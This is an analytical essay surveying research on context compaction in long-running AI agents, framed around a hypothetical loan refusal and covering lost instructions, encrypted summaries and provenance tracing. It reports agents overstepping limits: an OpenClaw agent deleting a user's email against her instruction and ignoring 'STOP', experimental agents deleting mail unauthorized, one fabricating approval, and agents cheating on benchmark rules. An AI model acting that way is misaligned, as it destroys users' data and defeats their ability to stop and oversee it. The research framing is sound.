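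There is some evidence that agents do better when they can return to their original observations. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (Zheng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps its current understanding of a task in a compact form and stores the original observations in a separate archive. Links connect the two, so an observation can leave the model's view without being deleted. The researchers tested two versions of the agent on 150 software-repair tasks. The first could recover only evidence linked to its current facts and unfinished work. When something went wrong, the second could also recover evidence behind work it had marked as finished. The second version's success rate was 86.9%, compared with 80.0% for the first, and it used almost the same number of tokens.

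The result may not carry over to a loan. A failed software test shows that an earlier conclusion was mistaken, but the lender's agent gets no such signal when it compares 2,400 with 3,000 on day 9. A link from the line about freelance income to the contract could still have brought the contract back. But Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some evidence never gets a link, and their system has to look for it by matching words and file paths.

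A summary can turn an instruction into a description. On day 1 the lender's credit manager types, "Ask for proof of any other income before refusing someone." The day-5 summary records that "the credit manager raised the question of other income". The agent treats this as background and refuses the applicant without asking her for anything. Unlike the standing instructions, an instruction given partway through a task is part of the history, so it goes through the summarizer.

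The applicant should be able to challenge the refusal on the ground that the lender departed from its own procedure, even if every figure in the summary is right. She is unlikely to think of this challenge, though, because neither her documents nor the refusal letter would mention the instruction. Someone would have to compare the raw record with the working context to find the omission. OpenClaw tries to prevent such losses by checking each summary for pending requests. If the summary still fails after a set number of corrections, OpenClaw uses the best version available, marks it as degraded and warns the user that older requests may be missing.

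### Summaries that only the provider can read

In each of these cases, someone at the lender could at least have read the summary, but nobody there could read what OpenAI's own compaction service produces. The service returns an encrypted compaction item, which the developer sends back with the next call. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the item carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and is "not intended to be human-interpretable".

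Some of the history stays readable. OpenAI's reference page *Compact conversation* describes the output as all the user messages followed by a single compaction item. Earlier OpenAI documentation, which a developer quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, specifies that this item replaces the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning. But OpenClaw's *Compaction* warns that the provider doesn't have to retain every user message.

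So how the contract reached the agent would determine what the lender could read. If the lender's software pasted the contract into a user message, the text would probably stay in the context word for word, and the agent would have the figure of 700 on day 9. If the agent opened the contract with a tool, its contents would remain only in the encrypted item, if at all.

The item probably contains ordinary text. OpenAI's guide refers to the model producing a "summary". *Context Compaction Showdown* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI holds the encryption key and decrypts the item on its servers at the next call, and that outside tests found the prompts behind it were much like known ones. If so, OpenAI could decrypt the summary for a person to read.

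OpenAI's guide doesn't explain why the company encrypts the item. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic encrypts its models' reasoning to prevent distillation, which means training another model on a stronger model's outputs. OpenAI's item also carries reasoning, so OpenAI may have a similar motive.

The main differences between OpenAI's service, Anthropic's service and OpenClaw's built-in summarizer are these:

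| | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the shortened history | Encrypted item | Text summary | Text summary |
| What stays word for word | User messages | Recent turns, if the developer chooses | Recent messages |
| What the developer or operator can read | The retained messages, but not the item | The summary, but not the model's encrypted reasoning | The summary and the full saved history |
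| What the model provider can read | The item, since it holds the key | The summary, which its model writes on its servers | Whatever the agent sends it |
| What the affected person can read | At most the retained messages | The summary, if the operator discloses it | The summary and history, if the operator discloses them |

According to OpenClaw's documentation, the software normally cuts a long tool result to 2,000 characters before summarizing it, keeping the beginning and the end. If the monthly amount were in the middle of a long contract, the model writing the summary might not receive it. The model also receives only a marker in place of an image, so a photograph of the contract would contribute nothing. If the summary takes too long to generate, the agent can drop older messages without summarizing them and note how many it removed. In all these cases the full history stays on disk,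 where a reviewer can compare it with the summary.

A lender could end up with an unreadable item without choosing to. When OpenClaw uses an OpenAI model, it can store OpenAI's encrypted version in place of its own summary. Vaughan explains that Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, writes a readable summary with some models and gets an encrypted one with others. Inspect's recommended setting uses the provider's own compaction when available, but developers can request a plain summary instead if the lender wants text.

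But text summaries don't make the whole working context readable. When Anthropic's service compacts a conversation, it can keep recent turns along with the model's reasoning, which stays encrypted. Users may see even less on screen. *Session Compaction*, a proposal by benbrandt, would let agents display their summaries through the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to the programs people use them in. The displayed summary would leave out hidden instructions and encrypted data that the model still receives. Under the proposal, agents should show no summary if it could reveal something the user couldn't otherwise see.

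### Whether an encrypted item leaves a decision without a basis

One could argue that a decision made from an encrypted item has no basis that anyone can inspect. The argument has four premises:

1. The earlier history can affect the decision only through the working context.
2. After OpenAI's compaction, part of that history reaches the working context only as an encrypted item.
3. Nobody outside OpenAI can read the item.
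4. A decision has an inspectable basis only if someone reviewing it can read what the model relied on.

It follows that if the model relied on the item, an outside reviewer can't inspect the basis of its decision.

It follows from how models work that history acts only through the working context, and OpenAI's documentation supports the claim that part of that context arrives encrypted. The encrypted part may not matter in every case. If the retained user messages included everything relevant to the loan, the encrypted item might not have influenced the refusal, but the lender couldn't easily show this without knowing what the item contained.

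Nobody outside OpenAI can read the item for now, but OpenAI could decrypt items for an auditor. Developers can also examine an item indirectly by questioning the model. In the forum thread, a developer asked about information that remained only in the encrypted part and got an accurate answer. The lender could likewise send back the day-9 item and ask what the model knows about the applicant's freelance income. A reply that included 700 a month would be good evidence that the figure had survived, while a reply without it would be weaker evidence that the figure was lost, since a model can omit something that is in its context.

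The claim about what makes a basis inspectable is the easiest to dispute. The lender sent the full history to OpenAI and may have kept a copy, though whether it has to is a question about retention. With that copy, a reviewer could open the contract, add 700 to 2,400 and approve the loan without reading the item. People review human decisions in much the same way. Nobody can look inside a loan officer's memory, so a reviewer reads the file and asks for reasons. The reasons an agent gives, however, may not be the ones that led to its decision.

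This reply works well for the applicant, who mostly wants her loan. It shows that a reviewer can check the result against the raw record, but it doesn't establish what the agent relied on, which the lender needs to know to prevent the same mistake. If the item omitted the retainer, the lender should fix its compaction. If the item included the retainer but the model discounted it because it came from freelance work, other freelancers are probably losing loans too, and better summaries won't help them. A readable summary would usually show at once which of these had happened.

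The comparison with a loan officer is also limited because nobody chose to make human memory unreadable, whereas an encrypted item results from a provider's design and an operator's settings. A lender that could have had a text summary from the same model therefore has a weak case for demanding that the applicant prove what the lender's agent overlooked.

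## What summaries leave out or get wrong, and when that changes decisions

Even a summary that anyone can read may misrepresent the history it replaced. It can do so in four ways, and an affected person needs different evidence to show each.

An *omission* is something in the history that the summary leaves out, such as the retainer's 700 a month on day 5. A *distortion* is a point that the summary covers but changes, as when a monthly retainer becomes "irregular" income. An *invention* is something in the summary that has no basis in the history. The day-5 summary would have contained one if it had ended with "the applicant has agreed to reapply next year" when she hadn't agreed to that.

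*Loss of status* is harder to spot because most of the words can survive. A clerk notes that the client "may not renew", and the summary presents the end of the retainer as a fact. The credit manager's instruction to ask for proof of other income becomes a remark that the subject came up. Conversely, the summarizing model's own guess about the next step can later look like an order from the lender.

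One line of a summary can be wrong in several ways. "Some irregular freelance income" omits the amount and distorts the pattern of payment, and the applicant can show both by producing her contract. To show that a line was invented, she would need the whole raw record, because she would have to establish that nothing in it supports the line.

### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known report of an omission comes from Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, whose OpenClaw agent deleted email from her inbox in February 2026 (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had been working well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction at that point.

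A screenshot shows the agent running commands to trash every email older than February 15 that wasn't on a keep list. Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m. and "STOP OPENCLAW" two minutes later, but the agent carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

Yue attributes this to compaction. Her explanation is plausible, but the posts and screenshot don't include the summary, so they don't show whether the instruction was missing from it. A lost instruction also wouldn't explain why the agent ignored the new ones she sent. Perhaps it didn't receive them until it had finished its run of commands.

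### The inbox experiment

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested the same situation under controlled conditions. They gave an agent an inbox of 460 emails, asked it to suggest deletions and told it not to act until the user said so. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can run. The inbox came to about 157,000 tokens, and compaction began at 100,000, using OpenClaw's summarizing instruction. The researchers produced 20 summaries this way and continued from each with five different messages, such as "Keep going," none of which authorized a deletion.

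In these 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted email in 30 of them afterwards. When the researchers restated the constraint in the first message after compaction, the number fell to 13.

The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the constraint (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). These percentages are rough because they rest on only 20 separate summaries.

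The rise from 0 to 30 deletions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sessions after compaction were also later in the job, when an agent might be more willing to delete anyway. The fall from 30 to 13 is more convincing, because the agent had the same summaries and mailbox each time and only the restated sentence differed. But 13 deletions are still a lot when the agent could see the constraint. In one of those sessions, the agent wrote something resembling the user's approval and then acted on it.

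### How many instructions survive

To measure the loss more broadly, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 side constraints, which are instructions about how to do a task, such as never including the user's name in a reply. They inserted each one at the start of 150 histories of about 100,000 tokens, taken from chats, tool use and online research. After compaction, another model judged whether the shortened text still contained the instruction. On average, the compaction methods they tested kept 17% of the instructions.

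That average covers very different results. Two of the methods don't write summaries. One keeps only the last five turns and the other deletes individual tokens, and both lost practically everything. Without them the average is about 23%. In tests on longer histories, GPT-5.4-mini with OpenClaw's summarizing instruction kept 98% of the constraints in research sessions but only 6.7% in chats. The chats may be an unfair test. Each 100,000-token chat history joined about 128 separate conversations, so a model might reasonably have treated an instruction from the first one as out of date, although each constraint began with "For the rest of this session".

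An instruction's position also affected whether it was kept. In tool-use histories, one summarizer kept 36% of the constraints at the start, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those at the end. This is a concern for long cases, where the ground rules and first documents usually arrive early, as the applicant's contract did on day 2 of nine.

Asking the summarizer to preserve constraints raised retention in the chats from 1.3% to 24.8% for one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another, so most constraints were still lost. A separate extractor kept between 90% and 95% of constraints, depending on the type of history. The extractor is a small model that reads each user message as it arrives and copies any lasting instruction to a list, which the software adds to every summary.

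The extractor would probably have saved the credit manager's instruction to ask for proof. It wouldn't have saved the retainer contract, because it reads only the user's messages and looks only for instructions.

### Effective retention

Even if an instruction is missing from the summary, the agent may still do what the user wanted. To measure behavior, Wang and colleagues gave a model a request and two possible responses, one that followed the constraint and one that broke it. A model that has never seen the constraint will still choose the right response fairly often, so the raw score makes the summary look better than it is. The researchers correct for this with a measure they call effective retention:

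effective retention = (c_summary − c_none) / (c_restated − c_none)

Each c is the share of responses that follow the constraint. For c_summary, the model works from the summary; for c_restated, from the summary followed directly by the constraint; and for c_none, from a full history that never contained the constraint. A result of 1 means the summary did as well as restating the constraint, and 0 means the model behaved as if the user had never mentioned it.

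For example, gpt-oss-120b summarized the tool-use histories using Anthropic's default instruction and then answered the questions itself. It followed the constraint 58.5% of the time with the summary, 46.1% without the constraint and 98.3% with the constraint restated. Effective retention, the share of the possible improvement that the summary achieved, was therefore (58.5 − 46.1) / (98.3 − 46.1), or 23.8%.

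The researchers gave the same summaries to two other models:

| What the model worked from | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history without the constraint | 46.1% | 44.5% | 37.9% |
| Full history with the constraint | 65.1% | 45.7% | 39.3% |
| Summary | 58.5% | 59.8% | 45.8% |
| Summary with the constraint restated | 98.3% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| *Effective retention* | 23.8% | 27.6% | 12.8% |

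Compaction explains only part of the shortfall. Even with the full history, gpt-oss-120b followed the constraint only 65.1% of the time, which would score 36.4% under the same formula. The other two models did better with the summary than with the full history. Low values of effective retention are also hard to interpret. The method that deletes individual tokens kept none of the constraints in these histories but still scored 7.5%, perhaps because a shorter text changes how a model answers.

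Compaction reduced compliance far more when gpt-oss-120b could write its own response or call a tool than it did in the two-choice test. On six of the constraints, the model complied 73.4% of the time with the full history and 31.8% of the time with the summary. I would give this result more weight because the setup is closer to how agents work.

### Entries with no source

A summary can also add things. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 summarizing instructions from agent software and found that 21 ask for decisions or next steps, so the model writing the summary has to work out for itself what remains to be done. Loss of status comes about because the summary mixes these conclusions with facts from tool results, and the agent can't tell them apart afterwards.

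Min and Chen tested what harm this does by running an agent with OpenClaw's summarizer through 90 tasks, three times each, in a simulated set of apps. The agent failed 44 runs. They set aside nine because the task's reference solution was faulty. In 29 of the other 35, the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific entry in the summary. Earlier tool results gave no support for 22 of these entries, contradicted 3 and supported 4.

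In the most common pattern, which occurred in 15 runs, the summary changed a constraint. In one task, the user asked the agent to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary listed the next step as sending the friend the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. In another five runs, the summary added a deliverable that the user hadn't requested. One user only wanted a payment refunded, but the summary said to report the resulting transaction as well, so the agent submitted a number as its answer to a task that required no answer.

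The figure of 29 out of 35 isn't enough to establish that summary entries caused the failures, because an agent working from a summary presumably carries out its entries when it succeeds too. Other reasons for caution are that language models did the tracing, one scenario accounts for nine of the 35 runs, and the context window was only about 4,000 tokens, which forces compaction much more often than in normal use. In a separate check, about 91% of unsupported entries were correct, compared with 92% of supported ones.

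Min and Chen got better evidence by having a separate model delete the entries without a source before the agent saw the summary. On a new set of tasks in the same apps, the agent solved 73.2% in all three runs, up from 64.3% without the deletions. It solved 78.6% without any compaction. Across two benchmarks and two models, the gains from deletion ranged from 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points.

In one of these tasks, a user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded a decision to omit meditation, so the agent deleted that line instead of changing the answer to "no". The agent failed in two of three runs but got the task right in the third, with the same entry. A bad entry makes a wrong decision more likely but doesn't guarantee one, so finding such an entry in the applicant's summary wouldn't prove that it led to her refusal.

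### Missing caveats

The losses described so far concern instructions and plans. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines judgments about companies, which are closer to a lender's judgment about an applicant. The study used 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 earnings call transcripts, all from large American firms. GPT-5.4-mini shortened each document to about 4% of its length. Two other models then rated the outlook for the company's shares as bad, neutral or good, both from the full text and from the summary.

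The judgment changed for 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls. Models can judge the same text differently each time, so the researchers also had them read the full text again. That alone changed 7.0% of the judgments for filings and 5.7% for calls.

Many of the summaries were accurate in what they included but left out important qualifications. Lee and colleagues divided each document into single facts and marked those that put a headline result in context, such as a caveat, a comparison or an offsetting cost. These made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% in the summaries. On one call, managers at Lockheed Martin described a business opportunity as fluid and not yet quantifiable. A summary that mentioned the opportunity without that remark would make it seem more certain than the managers had said, even though every statement in the summary was true.

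The researchers then added the missing context back to summaries that had changed a judgment, which restored the original judgment for 37% of the filings. Adding the same number of random or boilerplate facts restored it for 16–19%, so the extra length explains only part of the recovery. For calls, the gap was smaller (33% against 19–27%). Asking the summarizer to keep the context of each point lowered the rate of changed judgments in filings from 31.5% to 21.2%.

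A summary can change a model's judgment without making it worse, since the standard here is only what the same model concluded from the full text. The researchers also tried their summaries in a commercial system for forecasting share returns, where ordinary summaries made the forecasts less accurate. But when an agent chose among several summaries by checking them against the source, the forecasts were 8.3% more accurate than with the full documents. So when a reviewer reruns a decision on the full record, the new answer may not be the correct one.

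### Repeated compaction

Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, measured what happens when a summary is summarized again. They took 20 sets of instructions that developers had written for their agents and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 halve the length five times with Claude Code's summarizing command. The text kept 53% of its safety rules after the first round and 10% after the fifth.

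Heavy losses were likely, because five halvings leave about 3% of the original length and the researchers truncated any output over its limit before scoring it. Claude Code also reloads standing instructions after compaction, which protects many such rules in practice. The 10% figure is therefore a better guide to what happens to material that reaches the agent only once, such as an applicant's documents.

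In the researchers' opening example, compaction drops the line "Patient is allergic to penicillin" from a patient's history, and the agent recommends amoxicillin, a drug of the same class. The line implies a prohibition but is phrased as a fact, and models often miss this. In a test of 50 safety rules, GPT-5.4-mini recognized every rule phrased as a command but only 62% of the same rules phrased as facts. People who write to a lender or a benefits office mostly state facts, so a summarizer told to preserve every rule might still discard what they wrote.

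Zerhoudi and colleagues also tested how summaries affect decisions, and found a smaller effect. They built 200 medical scenarios in which an agent had to either go ahead or refuse, based partly on official drug warnings. Sonnet's summary kept 81% of the constraints, and the agent's accuracy fell from 96.5% with the full text to 92.5% with the summary.

In simulated customer service, the effect of removing the second half of a company's policy depended on the company. Agents given only the first half of a retailer's policy completed 29.2% of their tasks, compared with 28.6% when given the whole policy. For an airline, the same cut reduced their success rate from 34.2% to 15.4%.

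### When a lost rule makes no difference

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* directly tests whether agents break the rules that their summaries drop. In one part, agents had to rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary dropped about one of the three rules and the tenth dropped about two, even though the summarizing instruction was to include constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

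Yet the agents seldom broke a rule, even after a summary had dropped it. The researchers tracked each rule from one compaction to the next and found that agents broke it in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) when the summary had dropped it and in 3 of 1,040 cases (0.3%) when the summary had kept it. In 10 of the 12 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, it did so before any compaction.

The other part used 44 recorded sessions in which programmers worked with a coding agent. The summaries kept 81% of the 269 constraints the users had set. Agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%), compared with 26 of the 137 kept ones (19%). The researchers say the difference could be due to chance. If dropping a constraint had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear in about 28% of such samples.

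But a sample of 24 is too small to rule out a real effect. In both parts of the study, dropped rules had about twice the odds of being broken, as one would expect if losing them did some harm. The safest conclusion is that the effect in these settings is either small or absent.

This can be reconciled with the inbox experiment. Half of the dropped constraints in the programmers' sessions never became relevant again, whereas the inbox constraint prohibited the action that the rest of the task led to, and the agent could take that action at any moment. A lost rule probably matters most when it is the only thing keeping the agent from an obvious next step. The credit manager's instruction is a rule of this kind, because an agent that has found an income below 3,000 will naturally move on to the refusal.

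### Letters and verbal promises

According to the benchmark study, agents cope so well with compaction partly because the goal in most tests is fixed and the agent's work is in files, which it can reopen to recover what the summary lost. Two of the models scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens.

The programmers' sessions fit this explanation. Summaries lost only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can tell from a half-built button that the user wanted a button, but nothing in the code shows that the user asked it not to touch the database.

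None of these studies tests a letter or a verbal promise, so their findings apply to those only by analogy. An agent can reopen a letter, as it can a file, if the lender still has it. But a coding agent has to return to its files to edit them, while a lender's agent can write a refusal without reopening the applicant's contract, unless a link in the summary prompts it to.

A verbal promise is at greater risk. Suppose a loan officer tells the applicant by telephone on day 4 that she can send more evidence before the lender decides, then notes this in the agent's chat. The note is an instruction about how to handle the case, and summaries often omit such instructions. No other document mentions the promise, so after compaction the agent would have to search its own old messages for a note it has no reason to suspect exists.

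The applicant also can't intervene the way a user can. Yue saw what her agent was doing and ran to stop it, and a programmer can repeat an instruction when the agent stops following it. The applicant remembers the promise, but she learns that the agent has lost it only when she receives the refusal.

### From experiments to decisions about people

These studies show that compaction can change a decision even when everything else stays the same. They also suggest that early material, prohibitions, caveats and facts that work as rules are most at risk. But none of them observed a real decision about a loan, a benefit or a job. Models made the judgments about companies, and the medical cases were constructed. We also can't use them to estimate how often this happens at any particular lender, because retention ran from 0% to 98% within a single study, depending on the summarizer, its instruction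 and the type of history. The models tested were older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may write better summaries.

A missing fact changes a decision only for people close to the cutoff, so summaries can lose a fact more often than they cause a wrong decision. Suppose a lender's summaries lose a second income in 20% of files, and one applicant in ten qualifies only with a second income. If losing the income is unrelated to needing it, the lender wrongly refuses 2% of its applicants. But they may well be related. People with several sources of income tend to send in more documents, with more that needs explaining, and the study of company filings suggests that summaries drop explanations first. The true figure could then be well above 2%.

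Complaints would reveal only some of the errors. If a summary omits a debt and the lender approves the loan as a result, the borrower is unlikely to object. The lender would have to check a sample of approved files as well as refused ones to learn how often its summaries are wrong.

This research is most useful to the applicant at the start of a challenge. If she knows that an agent handled her case over nine days, she can cite the research as a reason for someone to read the full file, which may be enough to meet the triggering standard. The research can't show that the refusal was wrong, and her contract is better evidence of that. Finding out whether the summary caused the refusal would require re-running the case with the contract restored, much as researchers have resampled agents' actions under full and summarized histories.

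## How provenance records trace a summary back to its sources

To re-run the loan decision with the contract restored, a reviewer would first have to know that the contract had been in the agent's history. The provenance of a statement is its origin, together with every change it has gone through since. A good provenance record would let the reviewer follow links from the refusal to the day-5 summary, and from there to the contract. The step from the summary to the contract is the hardest to trace, and it is much easier to record during compaction than to work out later.

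### The chain from the contract to the refusal

The usual vocabulary for provenance comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, define three basic types:

- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a car. The contract, the summary and the refusal letter are all entities.
- An *activity* takes place over time and uses or produces entities. The compaction on day 5 and the decision on day 9 are activities.
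- An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. This includes people and organizations as well as software, so the applicant and the lender are also agents in PROV's sense.

An activity uses some entities and generates others. One entity derives from another when somebody or something transforms, updates or builds on the old one to make the new one. For the loan refusal, the record would run backwards like this:

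1. The decision on day 9 generated the refusal. It used the day-5 summary and the income rule.
2. The compaction on day 5 generated the summary. It used the agent's history up to that point, which included the contract.
3. The line "some irregular freelance income" derives from the contract, which the applicant supplied on day 2.
4. The lender's agent carried out both activities on the lender's behalf. PROV calls this delegation, and the lender retains some responsibility for the outcome.

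Because entities have fixed aspects, each version of a summary needs its own entry in the record. If the agent compacted again on day 12 and the software overwrote the old text, a link to "the summary" would take the reviewer to words the agent hadn't seen when it refused the loan.

PROV distinguishes using something from deriving something else from it. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity of painting used that paint, but the picture doesn't derive from it. Similarly, compaction uses every document in its input, but the summary may derive from only a few of them. Software can record the use automatically because it assembles the input. Derivation also requires that the source influenced the result, and PROV doesn't specify how to establish that.

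### Why one pointer is not enough

When a company copies a figure from one database to another, a single pointer is enough to record where it came from. Zep (2026), which sells memory software for agents, explains in *How Zep tracks provenance in agent memory* that a single pointer is not enough when a language model writes the facts, because the model receives several sources at once, can draw on any of them, and may use wording that matches none.

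The line "Salary 2,400; some irregular freelance income" in the loan summary could draw on a payslip, the contract and several bank statements. The word "irregular" appears in none of them, so searching the file for it would find nothing. A pointer to the payslip would correctly trace the salary but not the freelance income.

Pointers also go out of date. If the software merges the entries for "J. Smith" and "John Smith" as the same person, it has to keep the sources from both. If a later document replaces an earlier fact, the record needs to identify that document.

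Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, survey 71 works on tracing what agents do. (This is a different team from the one behind the inbox experiment.) They recommend that every entry in a memory store carry its source, the time, the supporting evidence, the operation that produced it and its later revisions. They also recommend labeling each entry as a raw observation, a fact taken from a document, an inference or a revision. In the loan summary, 2,400 would be labeled as a fact taken from the payslip and "irregular" as an inference, and that second label might have prompted somebody to check it.

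The survey extends PROV with relations that record whether one text supports or contradicts another. Provenance records need these relations because a statement can derive from a source that doesn't support it. For example, the line about freelance income derives from the contract, but the contract contradicts the word "irregular".

A reviewer also needs to know how each link got into the record. The survey distinguishes three origins:

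| Origin of the link | Example from the loan case | How far to rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| The software records it as it happens | The contract was in the compaction's input | Anyone with the log can check it |
| The model states it | The summary cites the contract for "irregular freelance income" | Weakest, since the model can cite a document that doesn't support the line |
| A person or another model judges it later | The contract supports "freelance income" but not "irregular" | Depends on the judge, and on whether others would agree |

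A more detailed log doesn't always make an agent easier to audit. According to Wang and colleagues' survey, even a log of every token wouldn't show whether a source supports a statement, because that takes a judgment about what both texts mean. This affects what a lender should spend money on. Wang and colleagues suggest logging each step of the agent's work and spending the rest of the budget on a procedure for making such judgments and the means to rerun steps.

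Existing memory systems do little of this. None of those in the survey fully handles conflicts between entries or checks entries against evidence. Ding and colleagues, who surveyed 435 works, also found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on governing it.

### Summaries backed by the raw record

If each line of a summary has a link to its source, the agent itself can follow the link when the summary isn't detailed enough. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, built a system called TierMem that works this way:

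1. The software saves the full history in pages of about 1,000 tokens. The pages never change, and each has a permanent identifier.
2. When a page is full, a model writes short summary entries for it, and the software attaches the page's identifier to each entry.
3. When a question arrives, the system fetches the most relevant entries. A small model, called the router, judges whether they are enough to answer it.
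4. If they are, the agent answers from the entries. If they aren't, the system reads the linked pages and, if necessary, makes a limited search of the other pages.
5. The system can save what it found as a new entry, with a link to the page.

Zhu and colleagues tested TierMem on 1,540 questions about long conversations, without the last step:

| What the agent could use | Accuracy | Input tokens per question | Seconds per question |
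|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 1.2 |
| Summaries, with the raw record on demand | 85.1% | 3,980 | 6.8 |
| The raw record every time | 87.3% | 7,398 | 17.2 |

Consulting the raw record on demand recovered most of the accuracy lost by summarizing, and took well under half as long as using the raw record for every question. The researchers report a 54.1% reduction in input tokens, but this excludes the 584 tokens per question that the router reads. With those included, the reduction is about 46%. Less of the lost accuracy was recovered on a second set of questions, where accuracy was 67.8% with summaries, 75.2% with the raw record on demand and 80.8% with the raw record every time.

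The links themselves account for a small part of the gain. Without them, the system had to search all the pages whenever the summaries didn't contain enough to answer a question. Its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 77.5% on those questions and from 85.1% to 83.6% overall.

The larger weakness is that the router has to detect when something is missing from the summaries. It identified 71.7% of the questions that the raw record could answer and the summaries couldn't. Using the summaries alone led to 378 wrong answers, often because the summaries omitted the answer or replaced it with something vaguer, such as "her home country" for Sweden. The router relied on the summaries for 106 of these questions, and for 96 of those the summaries didn't contain the answer.

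In the loan case, a router might well detect that "some irregular freelance income" has no amount, because Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to find missing exact values. If the summary had read only "salary 2,400", it would have looked complete, and the router would probably have let the agent compare 2,400 with 3,000 and refuse the loan.

### Graphs that keep superseded facts

Zep's own product stores memory as a graph. It keeps each message or document, called an episode, exactly as it arrived. A language model then extracts people and things, which become points in the graph, and facts, which become lines between them. Each fact has a list of every episode that established, confirmed or contradicted it. When two points merge, the software combines their lists.

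Zep also records when each fact was true, separately from when the system learned it. A fact that stops being true stays in the graph with an end date and a link to the episode that ended it. In the variation of the loan case where the client cancels the retainer on day 8, the graph would show both dates if the applicant reported the cancellation on day 10. A reviewer could then separate what was true on day 9 from what the lender could have known that day.

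When only some of a fact's sources are verified, Zep lets the application decide whether one verified source is enough or every source must be verified. In the company's medical examples, an unverified report of an allergy should still block a prescription, but every source for a record of consent to a procedure should be verified. A lender could reasonably apply both standards to the same income. An unverified mention of a retainer should be enough for the lender to delay a refusal and ask for proof, even if approval requires the contract.

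When somebody deletes an episode, Zep's software removes a fact only if no other episode supports it. It doesn't rewrite summaries of points that other episodes still support, so a summary may still reflect the deleted episode. A reviewer following the links would then find no source for part of the summary. Zep has a commercial interest in this design, and its account gives no figures for how often the links are correct.

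### Missing citations and unsupported statements

A summary line can be true even if the source it links to doesn't support it, because the support may be elsewhere in the history. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, measured how often this happens. They compared 400 entries that language models had written to memory stores, 200 from each of two collections of long conversations, with two sets of evidence. The first set contained only the passages the entry cited. The second also included up to 12 passages that a keyword search had found in the earlier history.

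To judge an entry, they broke it into everything that has to hold for the whole to be true. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires that the user moved, that there was a new job and that the job was the reason. In their notation, an entry m with requirements O(m) has support from evidence E only if E supports every requirement:

Y(m, E) = 1 if E supports every o in O(m), and 0 otherwise.

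The loan summary's line about freelance income makes at least two claims, that the applicant has such income and that it is irregular. The contract supports the first claim but contradicts the second, so it does not support the line as a whole.

The citations alone did not adequately support 42.5% of the entries in one collection and 51.0% in the other. In both, the wider search found support for about 60% of these entries, leaving roughly a fifth of all entries without adequate support. The search stopped at 12 passages, so it may have missed support for some of those. Models made most of the judgments, and people who checked a sample agreed with 96% of the judgments in it.

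These entries come from memory stores, so the result may not hold for compaction summaries. It still suggests caution about treating a missing citation as proof that a statement is unfounded. An applicant who finds a line without a proper source has good reason to ask for a review, and the lender should then search the rest of the file before conceding or defending the line.

One of the unsupported entries shows how a model can go wrong even when each part of an entry has a source. In the conversation, Sharon Brown hopes to set up a sports academy, and a separate passage describes her social network as supportive. The memory entry stated that she was building the academy with her network's support, but the conversation did not establish that she was building it or that her network supported the project.

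Models were poor at catching unsupported entries. When Liu and Zhao had three models decide which entries to keep, the models kept between 59% and 90% of the unsupported ones, depending on the model and the method. Showing the models more of the history helped them keep valid entries with incomplete citations, and one model went from keeping 58.0% of these to 95.5%. But the same change made two of the three models accept more unsupported entries. In controlled tests, unsupported combinations of facts were harder to detect when the individual facts came from different parts of the history.

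Stricter checking can reject valid entries. When the researchers asked the models to verify four extra details, all of them true, the share of valid entries one model accepted fell from 93.3% to 2.6%. A lender that automatically deleted every line without a convincing source could lose much accurate information, perhaps including the retainer. Min and Chen got better results from deleting unsourced entries, but their agent worked in simulated apps, where it could often look things up again.

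### When provenance helps find the evidence

A reviewer with the raw record still has to find the relevant parts, and provenance can help with that too. Wang, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?*, using 2,000 questions about the recorded work of agents. Several of the researchers also worked on the evidence-tracing survey. In their test, a search succeeded only if it returned every passage needed for the answer within 2,048 tokens.

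Dividing each history into blocks of 512 tokens gave a success rate of 53.7%. Dividing it along the boundaries of tool calls and their results instead raised the rate by 19.07 percentage points. Adding a graph of how these pieces were connected raised it another 4.55 points, to 77.3%.

The graph made almost no difference on questions about a single fact (0.19 points), but it added 11.83 points on questions that required several facts from different steps. The applicant's income is a question of this second type, because a reviewer needs both the payslip and the contract to get to 3,100.

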